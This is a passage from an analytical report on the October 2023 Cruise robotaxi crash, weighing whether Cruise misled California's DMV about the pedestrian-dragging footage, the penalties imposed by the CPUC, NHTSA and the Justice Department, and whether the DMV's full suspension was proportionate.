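There is no record of a hearing to weigh the DMV's account of October 3 against Cruise's. Most of what the public knows about that day comes from the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed. Cruise gave the firm unlimited access to its staff and files, and the report shows in detail what employees knew and wrote to one another. But the lawyers interviewed no regulators, so their account of DMV officials' reactions comes mainly from Cruise employees' memories, notes and messages. Several contractors from the crash scene also declined to talk or did not reply, some after Cruise had laid them off.

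### Which video the DMV saw

The meeting began at 11:30 a.m. DMV director Steve Gordon met with two Cruise executives, David Estrada and Jeff Bleich, at the company's offices. Eight DMV and Highway Patrol officials and six more Cruise employees joined remotely. One of the six, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, shared his screen to play the video. By mid-October Cruise had several versions of the video.

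| Recording | What it shows | How Cruise used it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | The Nissan hitting the woman, from one camera | Estrada wanted regulators to see it first, but there is no evidence that they did |
| 12 seconds | The Nissan hitting her, and her landing in front of the Cruise car | The agenda for the DMV meeting linked to it |
| 14 seconds | The Cruise car hitting her, but not the pullover maneuver | Cruise gave the police a copy that night |
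| 45 seconds (the Full Video) | The impact and the pullover maneuver, from nine cameras | Staff planned to play it to the DMV on October 3 and uploaded it on October 13 |
| About nine minutes, in two parts | The minute before the collision through to the emergency response, from six cameras | Cruise showed it to the DMV on October 13 |

Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that Wood played the Full Video, though some could not recall whether the DMV was able to see the dragging. According to notes from the meeting, he showed "the video" a couple of times, and a DMV official asked to see it again to understand the pedestrian's behavior.

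When Cruise played the six-camera version on October 13, a DMV official reportedly objected, "this is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" The remark suggests that officials had already seen the nine-camera layout, which is evidence against their having been shown the 12-second clip, but it doesn't show how far the recording ran. Three days later, a Cruise employee wrote that a DMV official had told him he believed Cruise's account of the video. According to the employee, the official also said that the department had missed the second movement because Cruise had not gone over the end of the video in detail.

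One Cruise attendee told the lawyers that he remembered the meeting the same way the DMV did. Cruise's security analysts examined Wood's computer and found the Full Video and other versions, but could not tell which he had played. Wood said his media player's history listed only the Full Video, but that he might have played the video in a web browser instead.

CPUC analyst Ashlyn Kong (2023), who worked for neither Cruise nor the DMV, swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* that on October 11 DMV staff said they wanted a longer video than Cruise had shared so far. The dispute is unlikely to have influenced that remark, because the DMV had not yet openly accused Cruise of withholding footage. But the remark is consistent with either account, because the footage the DMV had requested the day before was also longer than the Full Video.

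The California DMV gave a more useful description in its deployment order, writing that the footage ended when the car first stopped. The 12-second clip doesn't match that description because it ends before the Cruise car reaches the woman. A Full Video that froze partway would match, and something similar had happened an hour earlier at Cruise's meeting with NHTSA. After that meeting, a Cruise lawyer wrote that Wood's video "cut out before the vehicle started moving again". At least two attendees also recalled that Wood had stopped the video to take questions and never restarted it. Right after the DMV meeting, Wood apologized to a colleague for "bandwidth issues".

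The California State Assembly refers to claims that Cruise paused the video before the dragging, but Quinn Emanuel reports such a pause only at the NHTSA meeting.

The San Francisco officials who saw the Full Video clearly that afternoon noticed the second movement. So did two Cruise employees seeing it for the first time, and one compared it to a "jolt of lightning". If eight DMV and Highway Patrol officials had seen it as clearly, at least one would probably have asked about it. Some Cruise employees suggested instead that officials had looked away in shock.

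Most likely, Wood played the Full Video, but the connection kept viewers from seeing the end. Quinn Emanuel reached much the same conclusion. The DMV disagreed, and a spokesperson said in Transport Topics' *California Stops Cruise From Operating Without Drivers* that the department "stands by the facts contained in the order of suspension".

### Whether silence was misrepresentation

Whichever video Wood played, nobody from Cruise told the DMV on October 3 that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees had received that information before the meeting. Wood had posted it in an internal channel at 3:45 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 a.m. According to a colleague's notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". She and Wood later attended the DMV meeting, where the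 talking points did not include the movement.

Some attendees recalled Wood mentioning a "minimal risk condition". This isn't in the notes, and no one would have learned from the phrase that a person was under the car.

Cruise had also put an incomplete account in writing. At 8:28 a.m., Estrada emailed Gordon a summary of the crash that left out the second movement. Estrada had missed the morning's internal meetings, but he was a member of the channel where Wood had posted about that movement.

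Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that employees meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a fixation on correcting the early news coverage, and a habit of letting "the video speak for itself". Some evidence does suggest intent. One employee told the lawyers that a colleague who had been in the DMV meeting said "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Another had heard that the same colleague said something like "we dodged a bullet".

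These accounts are secondhand, and Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief afterwards does not prove an intent to deceive "in the first instance". That is a fair point about the employees' original intent. But if they realized on October 3 that the DMV had missed the dragging, they could no longer believe that the video had made it clear, and they still said nothing. Quinn Emanuel criticized Cruise for failing to correct the record, but attributed that to bad management too.

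On October 10, the DMV asked Cruise for the footage by the following day. Cruise asked to present it in a meeting first, and on October 13 it showed six of the nine camera views the DMV had requested. The missing views included the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the pullover maneuver most clearly. Employees cited technical problems but uploaded the Full Video that day when officials insisted. The six-camera version also showed the second movement, so leaving out the other views did not hide it.

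In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors and that its report covers none of General Motors' internal discussions. The report credits General Motors with urging Cruise to disclose the dragging in a later federal report, but gives no names or quotations. Smith also objects to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis. He is most critical of Cruise for continuing to tell reporters on October 3 that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after its leaders knew otherwise. He argues that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally. He thinks Quinn Emanuel's evidence supports that view, although the report's conclusions are milder than its evidence warrants.

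The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) told the CPUC that neither the Quinn Emanuel report nor Exponent's was accurate or complete. It objected in particular to citing Cruise's meeting with city officials as proof of good faith, but did not offer its own version of that meeting.

The misrepresentation ground does not require intent, so it could apply even if Quinn Emanuel was right about intent. It is harder to say whether an omission can count as misrepresentation when the rule does not mention omissions. Quinn Emanuel, which quoted only the testing order's grounds, did not address that question.

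The clearest evidence of misrepresentation is Estrada's email, which gave a written account of only the first part of the crash. The DMV did not cite the email and relied on the meeting instead.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has read a similar rule broadly. Its Rule 1.1 forbids misleading the commission by "an artifice or false statement of fact or law" and does not mention omissions either. In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the commission said that leaving out essential facts can violate the rule, even without intent. That supports the DMV's reading but does not bind anyone interpreting the DMV's regulations.

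### What the other agencies penalized

The CPUC's case concerned a phone call on October 3 and a blog post on October 24. According to Kong, Cruise's Jose Alvarado told her on the call that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. She also swore that he did not offer her any video, though Cruise's internal messages support his claim that he did. The commission objected to Cruise's claim in the blog post that it had "proactively" shared the full video.

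Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full facts. *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024) reported that Cruise agreed to the higher figure and that the commission approved the settlement on June 20, 2024. Claims Journal (2024) calls $112,500 the maximum penalty the commission could impose. It was the maximum at the judge's daily rate, but the commission's earlier ruling had also cited a law that allows up to $100,000 per offense.

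NHTSA's case was about written reports, which federal rules required to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the first did not know about it. His supervisor, a lawyer who knew that the car had moved again, suggested changes but did not add the dragging. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. It also amended four more reports. Judging by their report numbers, these concerned other incidents.

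The Justice Department brought a criminal case, which also concerned what Cruise had reported to NHTSA. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the case, so Cruise could avoid a conviction by keeping to the terms. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent toward NHTSA, but it does not show what anyone intended at the DMV meeting, which none of the three cases covered.

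### One crash and a whole fleet

According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise engineers and safety staff asked at a leadership meeting on October 3, three weeks before the DMV acted, whether to ground the cars until they had a quick software fix. Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the data did not justify grounding them, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

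His claim that the event was rare has some support. In the blog post attached to Kong's declaration, Cruise wrote that it had not encountered this combination of events in millions of miles of driving and simulation, and that standard industry crash tests did not include it. Exponent's findings also suggest that the error depended partly on bad luck, both in how the woman was lying and in a mistake on the map.

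A single crash is weak evidence of how often such crashes will happen. If they occur independently, one in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. Neither Cruise nor the DMV could therefore show how soon to expect another.

The recall is better evidence because it does not depend on a crash rate. Any car with the defective software might have dragged someone in similar circumstances. The harm could also have been worse, because Cruise's cars were programmed to look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block. Vogt reportedly said at the October 3 meeting that it was good this car had stopped after 20 feet.

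The DMV could have cited other evidence. On October 16, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were exercising enough caution around pedestrians. The agency listed four incidents, including the October 2 crash. An open investigation does not prove a defect, but with it the DMV would have had more than one crash to rely on.

The evidence supports a narrower finding than the one the DMV made. Cruise's cars responded unsafely to a rare kind of collision, and on October 24 they were still driving without the fix that Cruise described in its recall nine days later. Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent examined whether the cars were more dangerous overall than human drivers.

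### Whether a full suspension went too far

San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu said in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) that the suspension "vindicates" the city's safety concerns. But the city was already asking the CPUC to reconsider its August vote to expand robotaxi service. The problems Chiu listed were mostly blocked traffic and interference with emergency crews, which were not the DMV's reasons for suspending Cruise.

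The DMV wanted Cruise to fix its software and answer questions about disclosure. Vogt objected that the department was punishing Cruise for a crash a human driver had caused, which addressed neither concern. A better objection would have been that the DMV could keep the cars off the road only until Cruise fixed the software, but that fix alone would not have been enough to end the suspension.

The DMV had no formal penalty short of suspension. It could have asked Cruise for another voluntary fleet cut, as it had in August, but half as many cars running the same software would still have had the same fault. An informal deal would also have relied on information from Cruise, which the DMV no longer trusted. Requiring a safety driver would have addressed the fault more directly. The suspension came close to doing this, since Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, although it lost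 its passenger service.

The DMV gained more options on April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. The California State Assembly explains that the DMV can also restrict hours or require a person on board, and that a company can ask it to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem. If these rules had been in force in 2023, the DMV could have required drivers in Cruise's cars without suspending its permits.

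To address the disclosure problem, the new rules also require companies to send the DMV crash reports in the federal format for deployed cars as well as test cars. The DMV can also act against a company that ignores a preliminary request for information. For testing, the risks that justify action now include "exacerbating injury", which the Cruise car may have done after it first stopped.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* leaves one gap from 2023 open, because it still defines the required data recorder as one that stores only the 30 seconds before a collision.
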